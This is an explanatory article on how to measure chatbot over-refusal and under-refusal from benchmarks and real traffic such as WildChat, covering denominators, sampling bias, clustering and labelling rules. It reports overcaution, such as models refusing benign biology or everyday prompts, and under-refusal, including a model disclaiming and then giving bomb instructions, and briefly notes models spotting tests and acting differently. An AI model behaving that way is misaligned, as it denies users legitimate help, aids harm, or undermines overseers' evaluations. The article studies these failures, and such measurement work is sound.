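# Measuring over-refusal and under-refusal on real chatbot traffic

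## What over-refusal and under-refusal rates measure

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline some requests, because a system that answered everything would also help people commit fraud, carry out violence and make weapons. This training is imprecise and leads to two kinds of mistake. Over-refusal is declining a request that the model should have answered, and under-refusal is answering one that it should have declined. To measure how often each happens, developers and outside researchers either test a model on prepared lists of prompts or examine samples of its conversations with real users.

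Requests on the same subject can lead a model to over-refuse or under-refuse. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of borderline prompts, gives the example of a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. Models should answer this request, so a model that declines has over-refused. A model under-refuses if it gives working steps to someone who asks how to get a coat out of a shop without setting off the tag at the door. The two requests share most of their vocabulary, which is part of the difficulty in telling them apart. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that look like unsafe ones, such as "kill a Python process" (stop a running program), and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, such as "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2 model, asked where to buy a can of coke, replied that the request was harmful and illegal.

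Terms and definitions vary slightly between papers. Röttger and colleagues write of "exaggerated safety", while Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses "false refusal" and, for the opposite mistake, "violation rate". Cui and colleagues follow the common definition, under which a model over-refuses when it gives no helpful response although a safe and plausible one was possible. That definition works for single replies, but calculating a rate also requires sorting the requests into benign and harmful ones to get a denominator. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of cybersecurity tests, gives a more usable definition, the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. Similarly, the over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the model refuses, and the under-refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers.

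### Five figures from one million turns

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a chatbot handles a million turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. 5,000 of the requests are harmful, a base rate of 0.5%, and the model answers 500 of them. The other 995,000 are benign, and the model refuses 1,990 of them.

| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign request | 1,990 (over-refusal) | 993,010 (correct) | 995,000 |
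| Harmful request | 4,500 (correct) | 500 (under-refusal) | 5,000 |
| Total | 6,490 | 993,510 | 1,000,000 |

At least five percentages come out of these four cells, and people have reason to want each of them.

| Figure | Calculation | Value | The question behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal rate | 1,990 / 995,000 | 0.2% | How likely is the model to turn away a legitimate request? |
| Under-refusal rate | 500 / 5,000 | 10% | How likely is a harmful request to succeed? |
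| Harmful-answer prevalence | 500 / 1,000,000 | 0.05% | How much of the model's output is disallowed content? |
| Overall refusal rate | 6,490 / 1,000,000 | 0.65% | How often do users see a refusal of any kind? |
| Wrong share of refusals | 1,990 / 6,490 | 31% | If a reviewer opens a refusal at random, how likely is it to be a mistake? |

The 10% and the 0.05% are calculated from the same 500 replies, and the 0.2% and the 31% from the same 1,990 refusals. None of these figures is misleading when reported with its denominator. Without the denominators, "the model gets it wrong 0.05% of the time" and "one harmful request in ten gets through" could seem to describe two different products.

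Prevalence is the share of all assistant turns, whatever the user asked, that contain disallowed content. The example assumes that every answered harmful request produces such content and that no benign request does. In real traffic, a model can also write something abusive in reply to an innocent message, which adds to prevalence without being an under-refusal. An analyst can estimate prevalence from the replies alone, without judging every request. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used it for its GPT-5.5 model, as the expected proportion of all model outputs that violate a given policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a later model, forecasts that about 8.6 turns in every 100,000 would violate the harassment policy. An under-refusal rate can't be calculated from that number without knowing how many requests were harassing. If all the violations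 came in answer to harassing requests, the model complied with 86% of those requests if there were 10 in every 100,000, but with fewer than 1% if there were 1,000.

### Why the overall refusal rate misleads

"The refusal rate", without a qualifier, usually means the fourth figure in the table. For example, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines "Reject Rate" as rejected queries divided by all queries. The entry describes a well-calibrated rate as one where the model refuses unsafe queries and seldom refuses benign ones, but the formula doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of query.

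A second model can have the same overall refusal rate but make more errors of both kinds. Suppose it refuses 1,500 of the 5,000 harmful requests and 4,990 of the benign ones. That makes 6,490 refusals, or 0.65%, the same as the first model. But it answers 70% of the harmful requests, refuses two and a half times as many benign requests as the first model, and is wrong in 77% of its refusals.

Overall refusal rates in published results can mislead in the same way. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. A third of the prompts were benign and concerned ordinary human proteins, a third concerned proteins from serious pathogens, and a third were "dual-use", involving toxins or the most tightly regulated organisms. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.3%, even though Claude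 refused more of the whole list (74.6%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-5.5). Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.6% overall, but its refusals had almost nothing to do with danger, since it refused 91.5% of the benign prompts and 95.3% of the dual-use ones.

Weidener and colleagues therefore rank models by the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate. xAI's Grok 4.20 ranks first on that score, although it is only seventh by overall refusals. The score is an improvement, but it assumes that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, which are still set in legitimate research. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused only 17% of them. On 15 separate prompts that asked outright for help making something more harmful, it refused 96%. Whether that model under-refuses depends on which of these prompts one thinks it should refuse.

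Reporting only one of the two error rates is also risky, because a model can score perfectly on one while failing completely on the other. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless, while a model that complies with everything gets a perfect score on safe prompts.

### The same model with different users

If the number of harmful requests in the million doubles to 10,000 and the first model stays the same, it still answers 10% of harmful requests and refuses 0.2% of benign ones. But harmful-answer prevalence doubles to 0.1%, the overall refusal rate rises from 0.65% to 1.1%, and the share of refusals that are wrong falls from 31% to 18%. These changes come entirely from what users asked, though a manager watching the three numbers might conclude that the model had become more dangerous, stricter, or more accurate.

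This affects the over-refusal and under-refusal rates too. Benign requests range from recipes to questions about drug overdoses. Suppose that 990,000 of them are plainly ordinary and the model refuses 0.1% of those, while 5,000 are borderline and it refuses 20%. That makes 990 plus 1,000 refusals, or the 1,990 in the example. If a hospital network signs up and the borderline requests triple to 15,000, with the benign total unchanged, refusals rise to 3,980 and the over-refusal rate doubles to 0.4%.

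Language can have the same effect as subject matter. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of models on medical questions in nine languages, OpenAI's older GPT-4o declined 0.44% of questions overall, but 1.50% of those in Swahili and 2.00% of those in Zulu. With 400 replies per language, that is 6 refusals in Swahili and 8 in Zulu, out of about 16 in all. These counts are too small to rank the two languages, but they suggest that a product's refusal rate could rise simply because it gained Zulu-speaking users in South Africa.

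Rates also drift in production. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models in ChatGPT traffic. For the typical category, the rate varied more during the life of a single model than it changed between one model and its successor. Some of that variation came from OpenAI rather than from users, because the company was adjusting the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) and other settings during the same weeks. Still, any rate measured on real traffic applies only to a particular combination of model, period and user population.

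### Refusals by the model and blocks around it

A refusal may come from a classifier, a smaller AI system that watches the exchange and can stop it, rather than from the chatbot's model. Developers now use classifiers with their strongest models. *Refusals and fallback*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists them on models from Claude Fable 5.1 to the small Claude Haiku 5.5, and notes that benign work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can set them off. A safeguard block is a refusal, or a switch to another model, triggered by a classifier. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself and describes the safeguards as "deliberately conservative".

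According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's block ends the reply with a machine-readable refusal code, whereas a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that both arrive with the code, so this is worth checking. If the documentation is right, counting codes will miss every refusal that the model wrote itself, and searching the text for apologies will miss the blocks, which may contain no text.

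Fallbacks are even harder to count. If a customer has enabled them, a second, often less capable model answers the request that the classifier blocked. For about an hour afterwards, the system may send later turns of that conversation directly to the second model. Those turns aren't marked as blocked, because no model declined them, so an analyst has to check the usage record to see which model replied.

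Blocks can also change how much over-refusal users encounter without any change to the model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. The announcement does not give the number of biology queries, so the fallback rates before and after the change are unknown.

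OpenAI tests GPT-5.6 for disallowed content without the system-level safeguards, to see how the model behaves unaided. The published prevalence of disallowed content should therefore be higher than what reaches users, as OpenAI said of the equivalent figures for GPT-5.5. For over-refusal, the bias is in the opposite direction. A classifier can only add refusals, so testing the model alone will understate how often legitimate requests are refused. Outsiders reach a model through its developer's safeguards, so they often cannot tell whether the model or a safeguard caused a refusal. Of the 2,223 refusals that Weidener and colleagues collected from Anthropic's models, 99.8% gave a safety policy as the reason, and the researchers treat this as a finding about Anthropic's service rather than the underlying models.

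### Test sets and production traffic

Researchers can compute all five figures from either a static test set or production traffic. A static test set is a fixed list of prompts written or selected in advance. Production traffic is the conversations that real users have with a deployed model. Researchers sample these from a developer's logs or, if those are unavailable, from a public collection such as WildChat.

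Test sets deliberately include a larger share of difficult prompts than real traffic does. Cui and colleagues observe that random natural prompts produce very few refusals, so they had a language model rewrite harmful requests into safe ones that still look suspicious. For their hardest subset, they kept safe prompts that leading models had already refused. A high refusal rate on such a test set is partly a result of how the prompts were selected. Test designers also choose the mix of harmful and benign requests, which affects the overall refusal rate. The model in the million-turn example refuses 0.65% of its traffic, but it would refuse 45% of a test set made up half of its usual harmful requests and half of its usual benign ones. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on its own set of difficult conversations "are not representative of average production traffic".

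Williams and colleagues also warn that models can often tell a test from a real conversation and may behave differently when they do. When they asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from production. The evaluations covered coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour. None tested refusal, so applying the finding to lists like *XSTEST* is a plausible guess.

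Test sets remain the easy way to compare models on identical prompts, and they can reveal dangers that a sample of ordinary conversations will probably miss. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. But a developer deciding whether to release a model or loosen a classifier needs to know how many people the decision will affect. In the example, halving the over-refusal rate would prevent 995 refusals of legitimate requests per million turns, a number that can't be calculated from a score on a list of trick questions. Traffic also contains requests that no test author thought of. A forecast of a traffic rate can also be publicly shown to be wrong, because the developer can measure the same rate once the model is in use.

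## Choosing which conversations to sample

Before labelling any replies, anyone estimating these rates from real traffic must decide which conversations are eligible, which period to cover, how many items to draw, and whether to count turns, conversations or users. Developers can make all four decisions themselves, but outside researchers use public collections whose compilers have already largely decided which conversations are eligible.

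### What a developer leaves out

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which other companies build products on the models. They also excluded conversations with file attachments because their software could not process them. They write that their rates are "most representative of this filtered slice of production traffic".

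Excluding traffic distorts a measured rate only if the excluded traffic is sizeable and has a different rate from the rest. Suppose 30% of benign requests fall outside the sample, and the model refuses 1% of those but only 0.2% of the rest. The true over-refusal rate is 0.44%, more than double the 0.2% measured in the sample.

It is partly guesswork whether each exclusion raises or lowers the measured rates. People who opt out of data sharing or open a Temporary Chat often do so because the subject is private. Their conversations probably include questions about abortion, addiction or a violent partner, which an overcautious model may decline, and questions from people planning fraud who want to leave no record. Excluding these conversations could hide both over-refusal and under-refusal. Excluding Enterprise traffic probably hides more over-refusal than under-refusal, since a hospital's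 pharmacists or a bank's security team ask alarming questions for good reasons. API traffic includes products whose instructions make the model stricter or laxer than it is in ChatGPT, and scripts that can send the same harmful request thousands of times. With Codex, the harm may be an action, such as an attack on someone's server, and a refusal may come halfway through a long task. Attachments include lab results, photographs of strangers, and documents with hostile instructions hidden in them.

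Excluding employees probably helps more than it hurts, because staff deliberately probe the model. Williams and colleagues separately studied about 120,000 Codex sessions, but these all came from OpenAI employees, so they are weak evidence of what outsiders ask a coding agent to do.

Researchers also filter conversations for reasons unrelated to refusals, which may make the sample useless for measuring refusals. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examined how ordinary conversations go wrong, using 100,000 English transcripts from WildChat. Before sampling, the researchers removed conversations that began with an immediate refusal and had no substantive exchange, along with any that WildChat's metadata marks as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. These filters suited their study, but anyone who reused the transcripts to estimate over-refusal would find too few refusals,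 and would have hardly any harmful requests for estimating under-refusal.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's models through a chat page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. In exchange, users explicitly agreed to let the researchers record and publish their conversations. The first release contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The extended release, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, runs to the end of July 2025. It includes each conversation's text, model, time, language, country and browser details, the user's hashed (scrambled) IP address, and the output of two automatic moderation tools, OpenAI Moderation and Detoxify.

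*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations from a free website where visitors could chat with one of 25 models, or compare two side by side, without registering. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. The conversations come from 210,479 IP addresses. Almost half are with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model, so a refusal rate for the whole collection would mostly describe Vicuna. The release gives the model, language and moderation output for each conversation, but Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW*, a study of whether users carry on after a refusal, that it has no timestamps or user identifiers.

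| | WildChat, gated version | WildChat, public version | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4,743,336 | 3,199,860 | 1,000,000 |
| Period | Spring 2023 to July 2025 | Spring 2023 to July 2025 | April to August 2023 |
| Models | OpenAI's only | OpenAI's only | 25, from several developers |
| Consent | Explicit opt-in | Explicit opt-in | Terms of use |
| Timestamps | Yes | Yes | No |
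| User identifier | Hashed IP address | Hashed IP address | None |
| Conversations flagged by moderation tools | Kept, except sexual content involving minors | Removed | Kept |

Neither site attracted typical chatbot users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users of each service, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot. WildChat users were most like Copilot's heaviest users. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

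People who test a model's limits add harmful and borderline requests to a collection, while other unusual traffic dilutes it. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in WildChat's later traffic from prompts that used identical templates for tasks such as translation. They ended their main analysis at September 2024 to avoid most of these spikes. Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of the repeated prompts in their data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that 3% of their WildChat sample consisted of a single greeting. Adding a hundred thousand templated translations to a sample would lower the over-refusal rate but provide no evidence about how the model treats a nervous patient.

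These collections are therefore poor guides to the base rate of harmful requests. Kireyev measured the share of English conversations whose first message scored above 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, on OpenAI's moderation tool. In samples of general WildChat traffic, the share was 39% for GPT-4o in late 2024 and 82% for GPT-4.1-mini in mid-2025. For GPT-4 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, it was 10%. The threshold is low, and many of these messages are surely harmless, but when two public sources differ by as much as eightfold, either one is unlikely to show ChatGPT's base rate. WildChat can still be useful for forecasting how often a model misbehaves in production, even if WildChat's users aren't typical.

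A newer source is *sharetrawl*, last updated in September 2026, which contains 244,484 conversations that users of nine platforms made public through share links. It keeps toxic output. Its maintainers estimate that public datasets lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months. But people presumably share conversations that are impressive, funny or outrageous, so a refusal may be in the collection because it was absurd.

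### What the public WildChat filter does to the rates

Anyone can download *WildChat-4.8M*, the public version, which contains only conversations that neither moderation tool flagged. To get the gated version, researchers must explain in detail why they need toxic data, and the maintainers turn down vague reasons such as "for research purposes". The public version is smaller by 1,543,476 conversations, almost a third of the gated one.

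The filter removes many of the requests that matter most for both error rates, and it removes answers at a higher rate than refusals. When the model answers a harmful request, either the request or the reply can trigger a moderation tool. A refusal is usually an innocuous apology, which leaves only the request to trigger the tool.

The million turns from the earlier example show the size of the effect. Suppose that each turn is its own conversation. Suppose also that the filter catches half of all harmful or borderline requests and, independently, half of the answers to them, but never flags a refusal or an ordinary exchange.

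| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Under-refusal rate | 500 / 5,000 = 10% | 125 / 2,375 = 5.3% |
| Harmful-answer prevalence | 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.05% | 125 / 993,875 = 0.013% |
| Over-refusal rate | 1,990 / 995,000 = 0.2% | 1,490 / 991,500 = 0.15% |
| Over-refusal rate, borderline requests only | 1,000 / 5,000 = 20% | 500 / 1,500 = 33% |

In the public version, the same model seems safer and less prone to over-refusal overall. But its over-refusal rate on borderline requests is higher, because a frank answer to a question about sexual health can trigger a moderation tool when a refusal would not. An analyst who studied only sensitive topics in this version could conclude that the model was much stricter than it was.

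Filtering doesn't make the remaining conversations harmless either. Zheng and colleagues read through LMSYS-Chat-1M and found many potentially harmful conversations that OpenAI's tool had missed. The gated version of WildChat is clearly the better choice for measuring refusal rates. However, its maintainers deleted 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's tool had flagged for sexual content involving minors, so nobody can use it to estimate under-refusal in that category.

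### Turns, conversations or users

Williams and colleagues sample individual user turns with equal probability and report rates per 100,000 assistant turns. Kireyev counts each conversation once and looks only at the model's first reply, so later refusals don't count. Zheng and colleagues call a conversation unsafe if OpenAI's tool flags any message in it, which gives 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. The share of flagged messages must be lower, since even a one-turn conversation contains two messages.

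The over-refusal rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by turn, conversation or user. Suppose that 990 people each hold one two-turn conversation and are never refused. Another ten people, who write crime novels, each hold ten four-turn conversations, and the model wrongly refuses once in every conversation. If all the requests are benign, the model has over-refused in 4.2% of turns (100 of 2,380) and 9.2% of conversations (100 of 1,090), but only 1% of users (10 of 1,000) have been refused.

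The turn is the natural unit for the over-refusal and under-refusal rates, because a model answers or refuses one request at a time. But counting every turn gives persistent users a lot of weight. Someone who rephrases a refused question three times, as users in Kireyev's data often did, can turn one misunderstanding into four refusals. Taking only the last turn of each conversation, as OpenAI's researchers did when they replayed WildChat, avoids counting the same episode repeatedly, but it over-represents requests that the original model refused, because some users leave after a refusal.

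A per-user rate has to state the time period it covers, because the chance of at least one wrongful refusal grows with the number of requests. At an over-refusal rate of 0.2% per turn, a person who sends ten benign requests has a 2% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, and a person who sends 500 has a 63% chance. These figures assume that refusals fall on users at random. In practice they fall mostly on people like the ten novelists, so fewer users will be affected, but each of them will be more annoyed.

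### Which period to cover

Williams and colleagues sampled two weeks of production traffic for GPT-5.4, from 12 to 26 March 2026, and more than three months for the original GPT-5. A long window smooths out seasonal patterns, such as students' homework, and includes a wider range of requests. A short, recent window more closely resembles the traffic the next model will receive. The researchers used long windows for their forecasts but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better.

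A fixed model's refusal rate can change substantially over time. In Kireyev's data, one frozen version of GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, refused 8.4% of requests that month and 25.4% in March 2024. These are overall refusal rates for WildChat conversations whose opening message scored above 0.01 for risk, not for general traffic.

As in the earlier hospital network example, a change in what users ask could account for the whole rise. The same version refused 42% of requests in the highest of ten risk bands. Suppose it refused 5% of requests in the other bands. If high-risk prompts grew from 9% to 55% of the sample, the refusal rate would rise from 8.4% to 25.4% with no change in how the model treated any particular prompt. An analyst can check for this by computing the rate for each kind of prompt and weighting the results to a fixed mix. In this example, March's rate weighted to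 November's mix is still 8.4%.

Kireyev's evidence supports this explanation. Adding the date barely improved a statistical model that predicted refusals from each prompt's text and risk score. If GPT-4 Turbo had been growing stricter with the same prompts, the date should have improved the predictions. The test isn't conclusive, because popular prompt templates change over time, so a prompt's wording may already reveal the month it was used.

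New users are one likely source of such shifts. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months in 2024, alongside a daily sample of all conversations. In the daily sample, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users hardly changed their habits, but later arrivals wanted different things. In WildChat, where a few people can send thousands of messages, one heavy user with a new template might be enough to cause a shift.

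### How many conversations, and from how many people

If turns were independent, a rate *p* with *n* turns in its denominator would have a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and its 95% confidence interval would extend about two standard errors either way. An over-refusal rate of 0.2% measured on 10,000 benign turns would have an interval from 0.11% to 0.29%. With 100,000 turns, the interval would run from 0.17% to 0.23%.

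Measuring under-refusal takes far more traffic because the rate is calculated only over harmful requests. At a base rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 100,000 turns includes about 500 of them. If the model answers 50, the estimate is 10%, with an interval from about 7% to 13%. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side would take about 3,500 harmful requests, or 700,000 random turns, so developers may prefer to sample risky traffic more heavily. For the prevalence of harmful answers, Sheahan and Carroll calculate that sampling 100,000 conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

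All of these figures are too optimistic if the same people appear repeatedly. A novelist who meets a refusal on Monday will probably send a similar scene on Tuesday, and the second refusal adds little information about how the model treats everyone else. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items per user, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. *ρ* is 0 if a user's turns are no more alike than turns from different users, and 1 if all of a user's turns have the same outcome. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative, and the standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. If 1,000 users contribute 100 turns each and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. The 100,000 turns then give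 as much information as about 9,200 independent ones, and the interval for the over-refusal rate widens again, to 0.11% to 0.29%.

When some users are much more active than others, *m* should be the average weighted by each user's number of items. If 99 people send one message each and one person sends 101, the plain average is 2, but the weighted average is 51.5.

Conversations in public logs are spread very unevenly across IP addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses from the public WildChat data because they looked like shared networks or had sent implausibly many conversations. These were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. In Kireyev's group of risky prompts to GPT-4 Turbo, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once.

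Kireyev also shows how much ignoring this can understate uncertainty, using an estimate of how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard error grew 6.55 times once the calculation grouped conversations by user. That corresponds to a design effect of about 43, so 29,936 conversations carried roughly as much information as 700 independent ones. The effect was clearly positive before the correction, but afterwards the confidence interval ran from −5.9 to +22.2 percentage points, which includes zero. The inflation for a refusal rate in the same data could be larger or smaller.

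The share of repeat users is a poor guide to the size of this problem. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, 76% of conversations came from repeat addresses. For GPT-4.1-mini the share was 96%, but the interval widened by only about a quarter. Analysts have to calculate the correction from their own data, either with standard errors clustered by user or by repeatedly resampling whole users instead of single turns. Taking one turn per user removes the dependence, but the result then describes the average user's requests, and heavy users count for much less than they do in the traffic.

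Both corrections require knowing who the users are, which a developer can tell from account logins. WildChat has only hashed IP addresses, which can make one person who moves between home and office look like two users, and colleagues who share a network look like one. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so Kireyev grouped conversations by near-identical opening messages instead. On the GPT-3.5 Turbo data from WildChat, where both methods were possible, grouping by opening message widened the interval less than fourfold, while grouping by address widened it more than sixfold. Error bars on a refusal rate from LMSYS-Chat-1M may therefore be too narrow even after the best available correction.

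## Deciding whether a refusal or an answer was wrong

With a sample of conversations in hand, an analyst has to decide which replies were mistakes. Every turn needs two labels, because an over-refusal is a benign request plus a refusal, and an under-refusal is a harmful request plus an answer. Research teams differ in the details, but a careful protocol has four steps:

1. The labeller reads the conversation up to the user's latest message, with the reply hidden, and decides whether a written policy allows the model to answer.
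2. The labeller then sees the reply, but not the name of the model, and records how much of the request it fulfilled.
3. The labeller checks the reply itself against the policy, since even a reply to an innocent question can contain disallowed content.
4. A second person labels the same turn independently, and the team settles disagreements by a rule that it chose in advance.

### Why the request and the reply need separate labels

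von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, separate the two questions formally. Whether a refusal occurred depends on the system prompt, the conversation and the reply. Whether a refusal should have occurred depends only on the system prompt and the conversation. They built classifiers for the first question and left the second alone, because it involves ethical judgements that vary with culture, law and personal opinion.

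A label for whether the reply is harmful can't replace either of these. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a safety classifier of the same name, uses the question about killing a Python process as an example. The reply is harmless whether the model gives the command or refuses to discuss violence, so a search for harmful replies would never find the over-refusal.

A label on the request alone can't show whether the reply was wrong either. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model refuses and another lists the steps. The researchers put about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from any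 model, and just 18 prompts drew one from all seven. Across 41,944 prompt-reply pairs, the prompt label and the reply label matched only 50.46% of the time. Most of the mismatches were safe replies to prompts labelled malicious, which is what a developer would hope for. Others may come from how the datasets defined "malicious". In two of the four, it meant an attempt to override the model's instructions, which may not involve asking for anything dangerous.

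The protocol hides the reply at first because seeing it can influence how the labeller judges the request. A refusal suggests that something was wrong with the request, while a calm, useful answer makes the same request look routine. Labellers who saw the reply first would therefore tend to judge the model's decision correct, and the measured rates of over-refusal and under-refusal would both be too low.

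Rao and colleagues showed annotators the request and the reply together, and told them not to let the reply affect their answer about the request. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators also saw both texts but were told to score only the safety of the reply. Such instructions probably help, but hiding the reply until the annotator has committed to a label for the request is safer. Annotators do need to see the request when they label the reply, because whether a text is a refusal depends on what the user asked for. Researchers can still hide other clues. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the annotator saw shuffled rows without the model's name or the automatic judge's verdict.

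Labellers also need the earlier turns, because they can change what a message means. "How much would be too much?" is an ordinary cooking question if the user has just asked about salt in bread dough, but it may signal a risk of suicide if they have just written about sleeping pills and despair.

Research teams settle disagreements between annotators in different ways. For *XSTEST*, two people labelled each reply, and Röttger and colleagues discussed every case where the two labels differed. Rao and colleagues used three annotators and a majority vote, offered an "unsure" option, and removed items on which no two annotators agreed. Removing unclear items is reasonable when testing a classifier, but in an estimate from real traffic it would delete many of the borderline turns on which models make mistakes. An analyst should keep those turns and report the rate with them counted each way. Von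 Recum and colleagues explicitly define the voting rule as the minimum share of annotators who must call a reply a refusal. If two of three annotators call a reply a refusal, it counts as one under a majority rule but not under a unanimity rule.

### What counts as a refusal

Röttger and colleagues sort replies into three types. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate. Full refusal is a statement that the model will not answer, including a reply that only suggests something else, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. Partial refusal is any mixture of the two. On the safe *XSTEST* prompts, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% and partially refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore either 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

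Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, look only at what the reply delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then provide the content, or do the reverse. The same reply can get a different label under each set of definitions:

| Reply | Röttger and colleagues | Rao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
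| Refuses, then gives everything requested | Partial refusal | Compliance | Full compliance |
| Does some of the tasks and declines the others | Partial refusal | Refusal | Partial compliance |
| Declines and offers a safe alternative | Full refusal | Refusal | Non-compliance |
| Misreads the request and answers something harmless | Full compliance | Compliance | Non-compliance |

If a model says it cannot help and then gives instructions for building a bomb, the turn should count as an under-refusal, because the instructions are just as dangerous after a refusal. When the request is benign, the same pattern is irritating, but the user still gets what they asked for, so an analyst could reasonably leave it out of the over-refusal rate and count it separately.

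Partial answers are harder to judge, because it matters which part the model left out. Suppose a user asks how a poison affects the body and how to give it to someone unnoticed. A reply that answers the medical question and declines the other is good, but one that does the reverse is an under-refusal. Rao and colleagues' definitions count both as refusals. Their human annotators could still catch the dangerous reply, because they also judged whether each reply was harmful. But the team told GPT-4 to judge harm only if the reply does not refuse, so an analyst who reused those instructions could miss it. The guidelines in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) avoid this problem by counting a reply as unsafe if any part of it is unsafe.

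Rao and colleagues also describe a harmless non-answer, in which a model asked how to make a bomb gives a recipe for a bath bomb. The model has neither refused nor answered the harmful request, so the turn shouldn't count as an under-refusal. The same behaviour can hide an over-refusal when the question is innocent. If the model avoids a sensitive subject by answering an easier question without saying so, the user is no better off than after a refusal, but a labeller who looks only for apologies will miss it.

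The reason for a refusal also matters. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, such as a model declining to give today's gold price because it has no live data. Two more categories cover replies that attempt the task but include an ethical or technical disclaimer, and a fifth covers ordinary replies. Of 3,500 replies that Pasch labelled by hand, 17.0% were ethical refusals and 17.8% were technical ones. Pasch deliberately oversampled replies with phrases like "I cannot", so these shares don't describe normal traffic, but they suggest that counting every refusal as a safety decision could roughly double the apparent number of safety refusals. Users voted for ethical refusals even less often than for technical ones.

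Some refusals cite both ethical and technical reasons. Pasch counts a reply as an ethical refusal if it mentions any ethical reason, while von Recum and colleagues allow several of their 16 categories to apply. A labeller also has to know what the model could do at the time. "I can't open that link" is accurate if the model had no web access, but otherwise it may be an over-refusal with a technical excuse.

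### Keywords, classifiers, language-model judges and people

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for stock phrases. This search wrongly flags some answers, such as GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster, which began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Rao and colleagues' keyword list includes "September 2021", once a common cut-off date for models' knowledge, so it would also flag a correct answer about an event that month.

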